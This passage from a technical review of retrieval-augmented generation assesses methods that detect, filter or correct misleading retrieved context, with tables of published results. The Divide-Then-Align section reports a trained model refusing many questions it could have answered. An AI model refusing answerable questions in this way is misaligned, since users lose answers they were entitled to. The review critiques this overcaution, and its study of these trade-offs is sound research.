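| 0.90–0.95 | 81% |
| 0.95 or higher | 92% |

SABER's estimates are accurate near 0.5, where the system decides whether to answer, and too extreme elsewhere. Answers that it rates at 0.92 are wrong nearly one time in five. This matters little under a rule that weighs right and wrong answers equally, but a medical system that had to keep errors to at most one in 20 couldn't rely on the estimates uncorrected.

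The estimates are also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of context. When the researchers left ConflictBank out of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B's faithfulness score on it fell from 88.5% to 65.3% and its accuracy from 79.7% to 54.3%. With all four models, always giving the open-book answer would then have been more accurate on ConflictBank. Accuracy fell by less than 10 points on every other dataset, but the faithfulness score for ConflictQA fell by 19 to 25 points. The researchers attribute the large drops to the unusual formats of these two datasets. If so, SABER had partly learned to recognise how each dataset presents false information.

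### How often the context is right

A well-calibrated estimate can become wrong when the system moves to a different document store, even if the questions stay the same. Pham Van and Tran correct for one such change, in the share of contexts that give the right answer. If that share was *π*₀ in training and is *π* in use, the new probability *P*′ of an answer from the context follows from the old probability *P*:

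$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0$$

Suppose one context in four was right in training, and the system estimates a probability of 0.5 that an answer taken from a context is right. In a store where three contexts in four are right, the same evidence justifies a probability of 0.9. This correction for the new share of right contexts is exact only if the original estimates are calibrated and right contexts look the same in the store as they did in training, as do wrong ones.

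Their own system first has the model write down its knowledge as separate facts and attaches a confidence to each. A small classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and the system abstains if no probability exceeds 1/2. On GRACE, where one context in four was right, the system's expected calibration error was 0.029 with Qwen3.5-35B and 0.054 with Llama-3.1-8B. Both errors rose when the researchers gave the system an incorrect figure for the share of contexts that were right.

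The calibration didn't carry over to ClashEval, a set of ordinary passages, 89% of which contain altered facts. With Llama, the classifier gave the answers an average probability of 0.49 of being right, but only 18% were. The system's score, measured as right minus wrong answers, was −29.1, which was better than most competing methods but worse than the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

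Good estimates also can't help much when the model's answers from memory are mostly wrong. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, 60% of those answers were wrong. With Qwen, the system scored 2.0, while reading the context and answering scored 11.4.

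## Detecting bad context and correcting or discarding it

A system that detects a fault in its retrieved text can correct the text, discard it, or correct the answer. For example, if the retriever returns the biography of Noel Black and the model then writes "Noel Black", a system that corrects answers checks the biography for support and removes the claim if it finds none.

Correcting retrieved context can introduce new errors, and filtering it can discard good passages. Checking an answer against the retrieved text doesn't help when the text is false, because the text then supports the wrong answer.

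### Correcting stored labels with GPT-4

Li and colleagues proposed a method called detect-and-correct for BioRAB, the biomedical benchmark whose stores hold labelled examples. GPT-4 judges whether a retrieved example's label is right. If it judges the label wrong, it supplies a new one from its own knowledge before the model under test sees the example. When the store has no labels, GPT-4 assigns them.

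They tested the method on two datasets with wrong labels and two with no labels. The table gives F1 in percent:

| Dataset | Fault in the store | Before | After | No example | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI | All labels wrong | 58.52 | 72.77 | 63.20 | 91.19 |
| PHarmKG | All labels wrong | 97.60 | 97.80 | 97.60 | 98.00 |
| SemClass | No labels | 6.83 | 75.17 | 77.66 | 79.33 |
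| Ade-corpus-v2 | No labels | 93.00 | 94.00 | 96.40 | 96.80 |

The repaired examples clearly beat having no example only on BioNLI. The gain on PHarmKG was one more correct answer in 500. On SemClass and Ade-corpus-v2, the model would have done better without retrieval.

The large rise on SemClass doesn't show that GPT-4 labelled the examples well. With every label wrong, the model scored 77.66% on SemClass and 96.80% on Ade-corpus-v2, both higher than with GPT-4's labels.

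The BioNLI score of 72.77% is also consistent with many errors. The model scored 87.62% when 20% of the labels were wrong and 60.09% when 80% were. If the score falls linearly between those points, 72.77% corresponds to about half the labels still being wrong. BioNLI has only two labels, so random labels would also be wrong about half the time. This estimate is crude, but Li and colleagues report no detection accuracy to use instead.

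Like the negative awareness test, this test can't reveal false alarms, because the wrongly labelled stores held no correct labels. BioNLI has only two possible labels, so a rule that swapped every label without reading the example would have completely corrected its store. The same rule would make most labels wrong in an ordinary store, where most start out right.

Only GPT-4 judges the examples here, so the results don't show whether the answering model can tell good examples from bad ones. GPT-4 could also label the new input itself, but Li and colleagues give no score for that. One possible reason to use a separate answering model is cost, since GPT-4 could clean a store of a few thousand examples once and a cheaper model could then use it many times.

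### Corrective RAG

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, also gave the detection to a separate model, but a small one that judges whether passages are relevant. Their system, CRAG, is the one that Yalavarthi later rebuilt. Its evaluator has 0.77 billion parameters and scores each retrieved document, usually ten per question, from −1 to 1. Two thresholds, set at 0.59 and −0.99 for the short factual questions of PopQA, decide among three actions:

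- *Correct* (at least one document above the upper threshold): the system cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip, drops those below −0.5 and joins up to five of the rest.
- *Incorrect* (every document below the lower threshold): ChatGPT turns the question into keywords for a web search, which replaces the documents.
- *Ambiguous* (anything in between): the system uses both the trimmed documents and web results.

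The lower threshold is close to the bottom of the scale, so CRAG discards all the retrieved documents only when the evaluator gives them very low scores. In early experiments without the *Ambiguous* action, the results depended heavily on the evaluator's accuracy.

Yan and colleagues trained the evaluator on PopQA questions outside the test set. The positive examples were passages from the Wikipedia article about the question's subject, and the negative examples were other retrieved passages. On the test questions, the evaluator's judgments of retrieval quality were correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. ChatGPT's prompt contained at most a few examples, so the gap reflects the evaluator's training on the same kind of question as much as any difference in ability.

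CRAG raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on rare PopQA questions from 50.5% to 54.9%. Variants of the system show where the gain came from:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 50.5% |
| Plain retrieval plus web results | 52.2% |
| CRAG without trimming | 49.8% |
| CRAG, always *Ambiguous* | 52.7% |
| CRAG | 54.9% |

Treating every retrieval as ambiguous produced half of the gain without judging whether any retrieval had failed. When CRAG didn't cut irrelevant sentences, it did slightly worse than plain retrieval. Cutting them therefore mattered at least as much as detecting bad retrievals.

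Yalavarthi reproduced CRAG in March 2026 with the same evaluator and thresholds but a different language model, Phi-3-mini, and Wikipedia in place of Google. On 1,385 rare PopQA questions, CRAG scored 54.4%, against 51.4% for a baseline that used only the top document. Results for each action were:

| Action | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Correct* | 754 | 78.1% |
| *Ambiguous* | 379 | 19.3% |
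| *Incorrect* | 252 | 36.1% |

Yalavarthi describes the 78.1% as a 26.7-point improvement over the baseline, but the baseline's 51.4% covers all the questions. The baseline would probably also score well above 51.4% on the 754 questions for which the evaluator found a relevant document. The split still shows that the evaluator's verdicts help predict which questions the system will get right.

These scores don't include the web search that is supposed to help with the other two groups. With Wikipedia results added, accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose to 23.0%, or about 14 more right answers, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. If both figures are right, the system must have lost about 30 right answers on the remaining questions, which the paper doesn't explain.

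Yalavarthi then examined nine question-document pairs with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. The evaluator relied mostly on matching names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of his own article and lowered the score of one about mitochondria. "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score even with a document that answers it, perhaps because film titles were rare in the training questions. Nine pairs are a small sample, but such an evaluator might well accept the biography of Noel Black for a question about the film *Black*, because the names match.

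A matching name also doesn't mean that the document has the answer. On 40 questions about people's religion, the evaluator most often labeled retrievals *Correct*, but the system got only 5.0% of the questions right. Questions without a name can lead the evaluator to label most retrievals ambiguous. This happened for 88.3% of retrievals on a set of school science questions, where CRAG scored 85.2%, against 84.8% for plain retrieval.

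### Comparing retrieved text with memory

CRAG's evaluator knows nothing about what the answering model remembers. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, have the model write down what it remembers and then compare that with the retrieved passages. The method needs no training:

1. The model sees only the question and writes a passage from memory. It may write nothing if it has no reliable information, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it wrote 0.69 passages per question on average.
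2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and marks where each came from. The model then groups passages that agree, separates groups that conflict and sets aside irrelevant ones.
3. The model proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are and gives the best-supported answer.

In one case, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage it generated wrongly named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage was grouped with it. Four other retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model correctly answered Jason Lee, with 95% confidence because several sources confirmed it.

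Wang and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from a Google search. The table gives accuracy in percent. Self-Route is a simpler method that switches between answering with and without retrieval:

| | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | Self-Route | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
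| Mistral Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 40.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing over Self-Route, which fits the researchers' warning that the method needs a model with strong reasoning.

Claude got 19.2% of the questions right either only closed-book or only open-book, and the closed-book answer was the right one in 47.4% of these cases. Retrieval therefore made about nine right answers in 100 wrong and corrected about ten wrong ones, which explains why it raised accuracy by only one point. Astute RAG gave the right answer in about 80% of these cases. This is close to a direct measure of how well the answering model itself can tell harmful context from helpful context. But the published figure combines the two kinds of case, so it doesn't show how many helpful passages the model rejected.

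Grouping the passages seems to matter more than marking which ones came from the model's memory. Removing the marks lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points and slightly raised it on trivia questions. The method might therefore work largely by counting the model's memory as one more source alongside the retrieved passages. This helps when the retrieved passages disagree with each other, but less when they all repeat the same error.

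Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a related prompt on both good and bad context. It has the model state the answer that the context implies and the answer it remembers, compare them, find the statement behind any conflict, and check that statement against established facts. Unlike in Astute RAG, the model has already read the context when it states what it remembers. The researchers used 2,250 questions, each with its original context and a corrupted version:

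| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Corrupted context | Original context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| With the comparison prompt | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The prompt raised accuracy by 15.1 points on corrupted context and lowered it by 17.7 on good context, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of contexts were corrupted (17.7 ÷ (17.7 + 15.1)). A more selective version applied the prompt only when Gemini rated the conflict as strong, on 30% of the questions. It scored 68.5% on corrupted context, compared with an expected 67.5% from applying the prompt to a random 30%, so Gemini's rating added little.

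To test whether the written comparison determines the answer, the researchers inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that no conflict exists and that the model will trust the context. Gemini's accuracy on corrupted context fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, though some of the drop may have come from Gemini following the statement as an instruction, which it partly was. The comparison prompt also raised the accuracy of three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, by 2.2 to 4.6 points. But inserting the same statement hardly changed their accuracy, so their gains may not have come from the conflict they described.

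### Repairing the answer claim by claim

A system can also leave the context alone and check the answer after the model has written it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of doing this on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked every passage of an answer that the source doesn't support.

A detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as containing unsupported content. A program split these into 7,926 claims, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model estimated the probability that the source supports each one. For each of the 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5, the system deleted the claim, replaced it with text from the source, or had a smaller model rewrite it. A final check rejected new text that failed verification or contained names, dates or numbers missing from the source. If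 a rewrite was rejected, the system tried source text instead, and deleted the claim if that failed too.

In one example, the source gives a possible prison term of 15 years, and the answer adds an arrest date that isn't in the source. Deletion removed the whole claim, replacement inserted the sentence from the source, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

The researchers then had three language models judge the results. The table uses Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts:

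| Repair | Answers judged to contain unsupported content | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 100% |
| Delete | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Replace with source text | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Rewrite | 70.5% | 79.3% |

The methods ranked in this order under all three judges, but the size of the effect varied widely. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 points when Qwen was the judge and by four points when Gemma was. The judges also flagged unsupported content in 74% to 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean, so the percentages are unreliable. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, since deleting everything would bring the rate to zero. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, and the measures counted this as kept content.

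The system often edited claims that were already supported. The verifier caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported according to the human labels. It ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but its precision was low because only about one claim in six was unsupported, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced more wrong flags than right ones. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text from those answers.

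When the retrieved source is false, answer repair can remove a correct answer. If altered search results name Albert II as the first animal in orbit, a verifier that checks answers against those results would keep "Albert II" and delete "Laika".

### When detection pays

In the earlier example of 100 questions, retrieval spoiled eight answers and rescued 20. A detector that rejects a share *h* of the harmful contexts and a share *f* of the helpful ones therefore changes the number of right answers by

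$$8h - 20f$$

A detector with *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3 recovers four answers and loses six, so the system gets two fewer answers right. The detector's balanced accuracy is 60%, better than chance. With the same *f*, it would have to catch more than 75% of the harmful contexts to recover more answers than it loses.

Let *S* be the number of answers that retrieval makes wrong and *R* the number it makes right. If a detector discards the context in a fraction *h* of the first group and *f* of the second, the number of correct answers changes by *Sh* − *Rf*. The detector therefore helps only if *h*/*f* is greater than *R*/*S*. A better retriever has a larger *R*/*S*, which makes it harder for a detector to help.

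When retrieval does more harm than good, evaluations of a detector should also compare it with never retrieving. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. For every 100 questions, retrieval made about 9.5 correct answers wrong and corrected 6.5 wrong ones. A detector that discarded all retrieved context would therefore score three points higher than plain retrieval.

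Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, proved that even a perfect choice between the two answers can't beat the better fixed policy by more than the smaller of *S* and *R*. If the system always retrieves, the only answers left to recover are the spoiled ones. If it never retrieves, they are the rescued ones. They measured both rates with five passages per question, taken either from a small pool that usually held the answer or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. All figures in the table are per 100 questions:

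| Questions, model and source | Rescued | Spoiled | Highest possible gain | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B, pool | 33.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B, pool | 44.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| MS MARCO, Qwen3-8B, pool | 18.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 14.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
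| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 9.2 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 3.5 |

With the Natural Questions pool, *h* would have to be more than 21 times *f* for discarding contexts to help overall. Even a detector that caught every harmful context would have to wrongly discard fewer than 5% of the helpful ones. With Wikipedia, retrieval turned many more correct answers into wrong ones, so discarding harmful contexts could improve accuracy much more.

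The last column compares a simple rule, which retrieves only when the model has low confidence in its closed-book answer, with the best policy that ignores the question. Both may read at most two passages per question on average, so the last two columns aren't exactly comparable. The gain of 3.5 also depends on lenient grading and falls to 0.6 when the whole answer has to match.

This rule doesn't use the passage, so it can't recognise bad context. The model's confidence still separated questions where adding one passage corrected a wrong answer from those where it made a right answer wrong, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. A detector that reads the passage should do better than this to justify the extra computation. Calibrating the confidence scores makes no difference to the rule, because a threshold tuned on labelled questions depends only on the order of the scores.

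Generating the closed-book answer also takes time, about 107 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, compared with 132 for retrieving and reading one passage. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took the same amount of time, the gains remained only in three of the four Wikipedia settings, where the rule skipped retrieval for most questions.

The same calculation explains why Astute RAG did well. With Claude, retrieval spoiled 9.1 answers per 100 and rescued 10.1. If the model handled 80% of each kind correctly, the gain would be 9.1 × 0.8 − 10.1 × 0.2, or about 5.3 points. The measured gain was 6.2, and some of the difference came from questions that both the closed-book and open-book answers got wrong. Because spoiled and rescued answers were almost equally common, 80% accuracy was enough to produce a gain. If retrieval spoiled 2.1 answers per 100 and rescued 44.3,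 the same accuracy would lose about seven points.

The formula assumes that the system discards the whole context and answers from memory. If it searched again instead, it could also correct some of the 22 questions in the example for which both answers were wrong, and get wrong some of the 50 for which both were right. Answering from memory also requires a prompt that allows it. The prompt in *In RAG We Trust* restricted the model to the context, and with that prompt the model scored about six points lower on ordinary retrieved passages than it did with no context.

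Removing one passage usually does less harm than discarding them all, because the remaining passages may contain the same answer. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter against planted passages that had an average false-alarm rate of 0.24 on sound retrievals, but accuracy on those retrievals fell by only 4% to 6%. A filter can also remove evidence that no other passage contains. *Self-RAG*, a system whose model learns to criticise the passages it reads, scored 47.8% on questions with conflicting evidence, against 49.2% for plain retrieval. *ConflictRAG* (2026) attributes the lower score to removing too much contradictory evidence.

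*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that keeps a fixed number of passages. When the filter kept all the evidence needed for a question, accuracy on 512,000-token prompts was about 71%, compared with 59.5% without the filter. But the filter dropped necessary evidence in 14% to 21% of cases, and the net gain was close to zero at the longest prompt lengths.

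## Training a model to discriminate

Most of the systems described so far leave the answering model unchanged and add a prompt, a probe or a separate evaluator. Fine-tuning could instead teach a model to tell helpful passages from harmful ones. What the model learns depends on the labels in its training data.

### What the labels need to record

To learn to recognise harmful context, a model needs examples of passages that made its answers worse. The researcher labels each passage with its utility (−1, 0 or +1) by comparing the model's answers with and without the passage against the correct answer. The model then learns to predict the label from the question and the passage, without being given the correct answer.

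*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for the gap between how likely its response is with supporting evidence and how likely it is without. This teaches the model to rely on the evidence. But a misleading passage can produce the same gap for a wrong answer, so the reward alone can't teach a model to recognise harmful context. Someone also has to grade the answers.

Labels can also go out of date during training. If fine-tuning changes how the model answers, a passage that used to harm its answers may no longer do so. One solution is to train a copy of the model to judge passages while the original keeps writing the answers.

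### BioRAB's contrastive training

Besides detect-and-correct, Li and colleagues proposed training a model to separate examples that help it answer from examples that don't. They used a triplet loss:

$$\max\left(\lVert f(x) - f(e_p)\rVert - \lVert f(x) - f(e_n)\rVert + \alpha,\ 0\right)$$

Here *x* is the input sentence, *e*ₚ a positive example, *e*ₙ a negative one, and *f* the list of numbers that the language model computes from a text. The margin *α* is 1. If the positive example is at distance 2.0 from the input and the negative one at 2.4, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero when the negative example is at least 1 farther from the input than the positive one.

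The choice of examples takes harm out of the training. The positive example is generally *x* itself, so the first distance is zero and the loss becomes

$$\max\left(1 - \lVert f(x) - f(e_n)\rVert,\ 0\right)$$

The negative examples are random sentences from the store, so training only pushes unrelated sentences away from the input, and does nothing to those already more than 1 away. It never uses the model's answers with and without an example.

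The negative awareness test requires a different skill from judging similarity, because its wrongly labelled examples closely resemble the input. A model that had learned to rely on similarity would tend to accept them.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the resulting Phi4 model on SDoH, the dataset of social circumstances. The awareness rate rose from 48.70% to 49.56%. The first figure is the mean of two rates, and if the second is too, both are below chance. With 464 test inputs, a rise of 0.86 points could easily be noise.

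The same loss could teach a model to recognise something closer to harm if *e*ₚ were an example that had corrected the model's answer and *e*ₙ a similar one that had made it wrong. For future work, Li and colleagues propose the related idea of training models to separate correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones. That would teach a model to spot wrong labels, but many wrong labels in BioRAB did no harm.

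### Self-RAG's reflection tokens

Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2023) was an early attempt to build the judgement into the answering model. The model learns to insert special markers, called reflection tokens, into its text. One kind indicates whether to retrieve. The others indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model has just written, and how useful the response is. GPT-4 produced the first labels, and a smaller critic model trained on them labelled the rest of the training data. When answering, the system can write a continuation for each passage and use the probabilities of the reflection tokens to choose among the continuations.

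GPT-4's labels describe the passage and the response and don't depend on what the answering model would have said without the passage. The altered search results about the first animal in orbit are relevant and fully support the answer "Albert II". A model that predicted the relevance and support labels perfectly would rate those results highly, even if it already knew that the answer was Laika.

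### SKILL-RAG: training on what the model knows

Isoda (2026), in *SKILL-RAG*, starts from the model's memory. The method first samples several closed-book answers to each of 87,622 trivia questions and records the share *a* that are right. It then asks the model whether it knows the answer. The model either says no, or says yes and gives an answer, and receives a reward:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
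| "Yes", with a right answer | 2*a* − 1 |
| "Yes", with a wrong answer | −1 |
| "No" | 1 − 2*a* |

For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If *a* is 0.9, a right answer earns 0.8 and a refusal −0.8. If *a* is 0.2, a refusal earns 0.6 and a lucky right answer −0.6. When the model says yes and is right at rate *a*, its expected reward is

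$$a(2a - 1) - (1 - a) = 2a^2 - 1$$

This exceeds the reward for refusing only if *a* is above about 0.62, so the model should learn to answer yes only above that level.

To filter retrieved text, the system splits it into segments, such as sentences. It keeps a segment *s* only if the segment makes "Yes" more probable:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid s, q) > P(\text{Yes} \mid q)$$

The training labels cover only closed-book answers, with no passage in the prompt, so the method assumes that a model trained to judge its answers from memory can also judge what a sentence adds. A false sentence might raise the probability of "Yes" as much as a true one. In Han and colleagues' test, models that had read only an incorrect page were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

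The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-2-7B:

| | TriviaQA | SelfAware | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 62.3 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 33.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 69.5 | 56.0 | 50.8 | 39.0 |
| Self-RAG | 72.5 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 39.9 |
| SKILL-RAG | 72.1 | 58.0 | 52.5 | 40.0 |

In SKILL-RAG's results, at least one other method beats it on every dataset, with both Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, although its introduction describes it as consistently better than strong baselines.

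Some of the benefit carries over to new questions. With Llama, SKILL-RAG gained 2.6 points over plain retrieval on TriviaQA, the source of its training questions, and 1.0 to 2.0 points on the other datasets. But these scores measure only final answers, not how many misleading sentences the filter removed or how many useful ones it lost.

### Divide-Then-Align: training a model to refuse

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) labelled each question by whether the model knew the answer and whether the retrieved passages supplied it. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in all ten closed-book samples. GPT-4o was given the correct answer and judged whether the three retrieved passages contained or implied it. In a check of 100 cases, its judgments matched people's 93% of the time.

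These two labels give four groups of questions. For each group, the researchers chose a preferred response and one or more rejected ones:

| Memory | Passages | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Contain the answer | Right answer | "I don't know" |
| Knows | Lack the answer | Right answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; "I don't know" |
| Doesn't know | Contain the answer | Right answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; "I don't know" |
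| Doesn't know | Lack the answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the right answer |

The training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

The first part, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The second trains the model to write the preferred response. The third trains a small added classifier to predict the question's group from a hidden state. The weights *β* and *γ* were 1.0 and 0.5.

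Sun and colleagues applied this to RAAT, a version of Llama-2-7B already fine-tuned on noisy passages. In the table, overall accuracy counts both right answers and proper refusals. The next two columns give the share of right answers when only one source has the answer, and the last gives the share of refusals when neither does:

| | Overall accuracy | Only memory | Only passages | Neither (refused) |
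|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.2% | 85.8% | 49.9% | 0% |
| RAAT | 46.2% | 76.3% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Divide-Then-Align | 64.1% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 65.0% |
| The same, without the "neither" group in training | 48.2% | 84.5% | 64.0% | 0% |

Divide-Then-Align's gain over RAAT came entirely from refusals, and it was less resistant to bad passages. On questions that Llama-2-7B could answer from memory but not from the passages, the original model lost 14.2% of its right answers, RAAT lost 23.7% and Divide-Then-Align lost 31.1%, counting refusals as losses. About 38% of Divide-Then-Align's refusals were on questions that it could have answered from memory or from the passages.

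The strict definition of "known" probably contributes to this. A question the model gets right nine times in ten counts as unknown. If the passages lack the answer, training rewards the model for refusing and penalises it for answering correctly.

The labels also don't show whether a passage is harmful, because a passage can mislead the model even if it contains the answer, and may have no effect if it doesn't. The training data does include some contexts that meet the definition of harmful, because the model knows the answer but gives a wrong one after reading them. Sun and colleagues train the model to give the right answer in these cases, but not to identify the passages as harmful.

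The added classifier could have measured recognition directly, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy. Removing the classifier lowered overall accuracy by only one point. Removing either of the two labels lowered it more, from 64.1% to 58.9% when training used only the label for the passages, and to 45.8% when it used only the label for memory.

Refusal carried over to new questions better than answering did. On HotpotQA, a version trained on the original three datasets scored 48.8%, compared with 26.7% for RAAT and 59.8% for a version trained on HotpotQA itself. Always refusing would have scored about 40%. On questions answerable from memory or the passages, the version trained on the original datasets got 30.4% right and RAAT got 44.3%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, overall accuracy rose from 46.8% to 56.6%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 72.6% to 59.1%.

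The best result came from ConFiQA, which has passages with altered facts. After training on other ConFiQA questions, the model scored 81.2%, and it refused 77.0% of the questions that neither its memory nor the passage could answer. In many of these cases, the passage stated a false answer and the model didn't reliably know the right one. The model may have used partial knowledge or learned to spot traces of the dataset creators' edits. Because the training and test passages came from the same dataset, we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

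### Labels from rescued and spoiled answers

In *MedTrust-RAG*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to labelling harm. In their system for medical exam questions, a verifier model writes reasoning from retrieved documents, and a generator answers from that reasoning. To train the verifier, they started with questions the generator always got wrong and used reasoning that led it to the right answer as positive examples. Some negative examples were reasoning that led the generator to a wrong answer on questions it always got right by itself. These are harmful contexts in the strict sense, except that they are written reasoning instead of retrieved passages.

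Other negative examples had different faults, such as unsupported claims or needless refusals. The full system raised average accuracy over the best plain-retrieval baseline by 2.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 with Qwen3-8B. The system also searches up to three times, so these gains don't measure how well the verifier recognises harmful reasoning.

### Predicting harm before the model answers

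Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, trained a model directly on harm and measured how often the model recognised it. Their system has a closed-book draft and five retrieved passages, and must either return the draft or revise it using the passages. They graded both versions for every question and labelled each revision −1, 0 or +1 by the same rule as utility.

In one harmful case, the question is who Henry VIII's second wife was. The draft answer, Anne Boleyn, is correct. The top passage describes her as the second wife but also mentions Anne of Cleves, and the revision changes the answer to Anne of Cleves.

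A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B reads the question, the draft and the passages, and predicts the outcome of revising the draft before the revision is written. The system revises if the probability of a correction exceeds the probability of harm by more than a set threshold. The original model still writes the drafts and revisions, so the labels stay valid.

The researchers trained on about 135,000 questions and tested on 25,870. The balanced accuracy in this table is a new calculation from their published rates:

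| Retriever | Drafts corrected | Drafts spoiled | Harmful revisions rejected | Helpful revisions rejected | Balanced accuracy | Gain over always revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (embeddings) | 9.32% | 3.05% | 53.6% | 4.0% | 74.8% | 1.26 points |
| BM25 | 10.58% | 3.33% | 57.0% | 5.4% | 75.8% | 1.33 points |
| BM25 with reranker | 13.42% | 3.06% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 1.10 points |

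The system recognizes harmful revisions well above chance. The gains are small because few revisions do harm and the system still carries out 38% to 46% of those. With DPR, the earlier formula *Sh* − *Rf* gives 3.05 × 0.536 − 9.32 × 0.040, or 1.26 points, which matches the measured gain.

A model could get such results by judging only whether its draft is right. To test this, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a second copy to predict whether the draft is right from the same prompt. With DPR, the second copy let through 74.1% of the harmful revisions, compared with 46.4% for the first. Final accuracy differed less, by 0.68 points with DPR, 0.23 with BM25 and 0.33 with the reranker. Only the DPR difference was statistically significant across three training runs.

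The first copy's success depends on the passages. When the researchers hid the passages during training and testing, or replaced them with passages for another question, the gain over always revising fell to between 0.18 and 0.25 points. Removing the draft also cut the gain, to between 0.56 and 0.69 points.

The fine-tuned model recovered 32% to 41% of the accuracy lost to harmful revisions, while classifiers on the unchanged model's hidden states recovered at most 13.5% in the same run. Fine-tuning may have created much of the ability to tell helpful context from harmful context, although the fine-tuned model also had far more adjustable parameters than the classifiers.

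These results are for revisions. Unlike in ordinary open-book answering, the model sees its draft and is told to keep it unless the evidence clearly supports another answer. The researchers also trained a model to estimate separately whether each available answer was right, as SABER does. With DPR, the closed-book drafts were right 47.4% of the time and ordinary open-book answers 49.1%. Using the trained model to choose between them gave the right answer 57.1% of the time, which was also better than choosing between the draft and its revision.

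The skill carried over to PopQA, a question set that was not in the training data and that supplied more than half of the test questions. In a single run with DPR, the system recovered 40.1% of the accuracy lost to harmful revisions on PopQA, but only 14.6% on Natural Questions, which was in the training data. All the passages came from Wikipedia, and each retriever had its own trained model, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to another document store or retriever.

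In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) added two small sets of trainable weights to a frozen model to predict the effect of retrieval on ordinary open-book answers. One set reads the question alone and estimates the quality of the closed-book answer. The other reads the question with five passages and estimates the quality of the open-book answer. Training adjusts the weights so that the log of the ratio between the two estimates matches the measured change in quality. On new questions, the predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.35 to 0.61, and the model didn't have to write either answer.

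The benefit depended on the retriever. With BM25, using these predictions to choose an answer recovered 4% to 60% of the possible improvement over always retrieving. With a stronger embedding retriever, the range was −4% to 33%. The negative values came from the HotpotQA dataset, where using the predictions made one model's answers slightly worse. Dado and colleagues trained separate predictors for each dataset and retriever, and did not test whether a predictor trained with one retriever works with the other.
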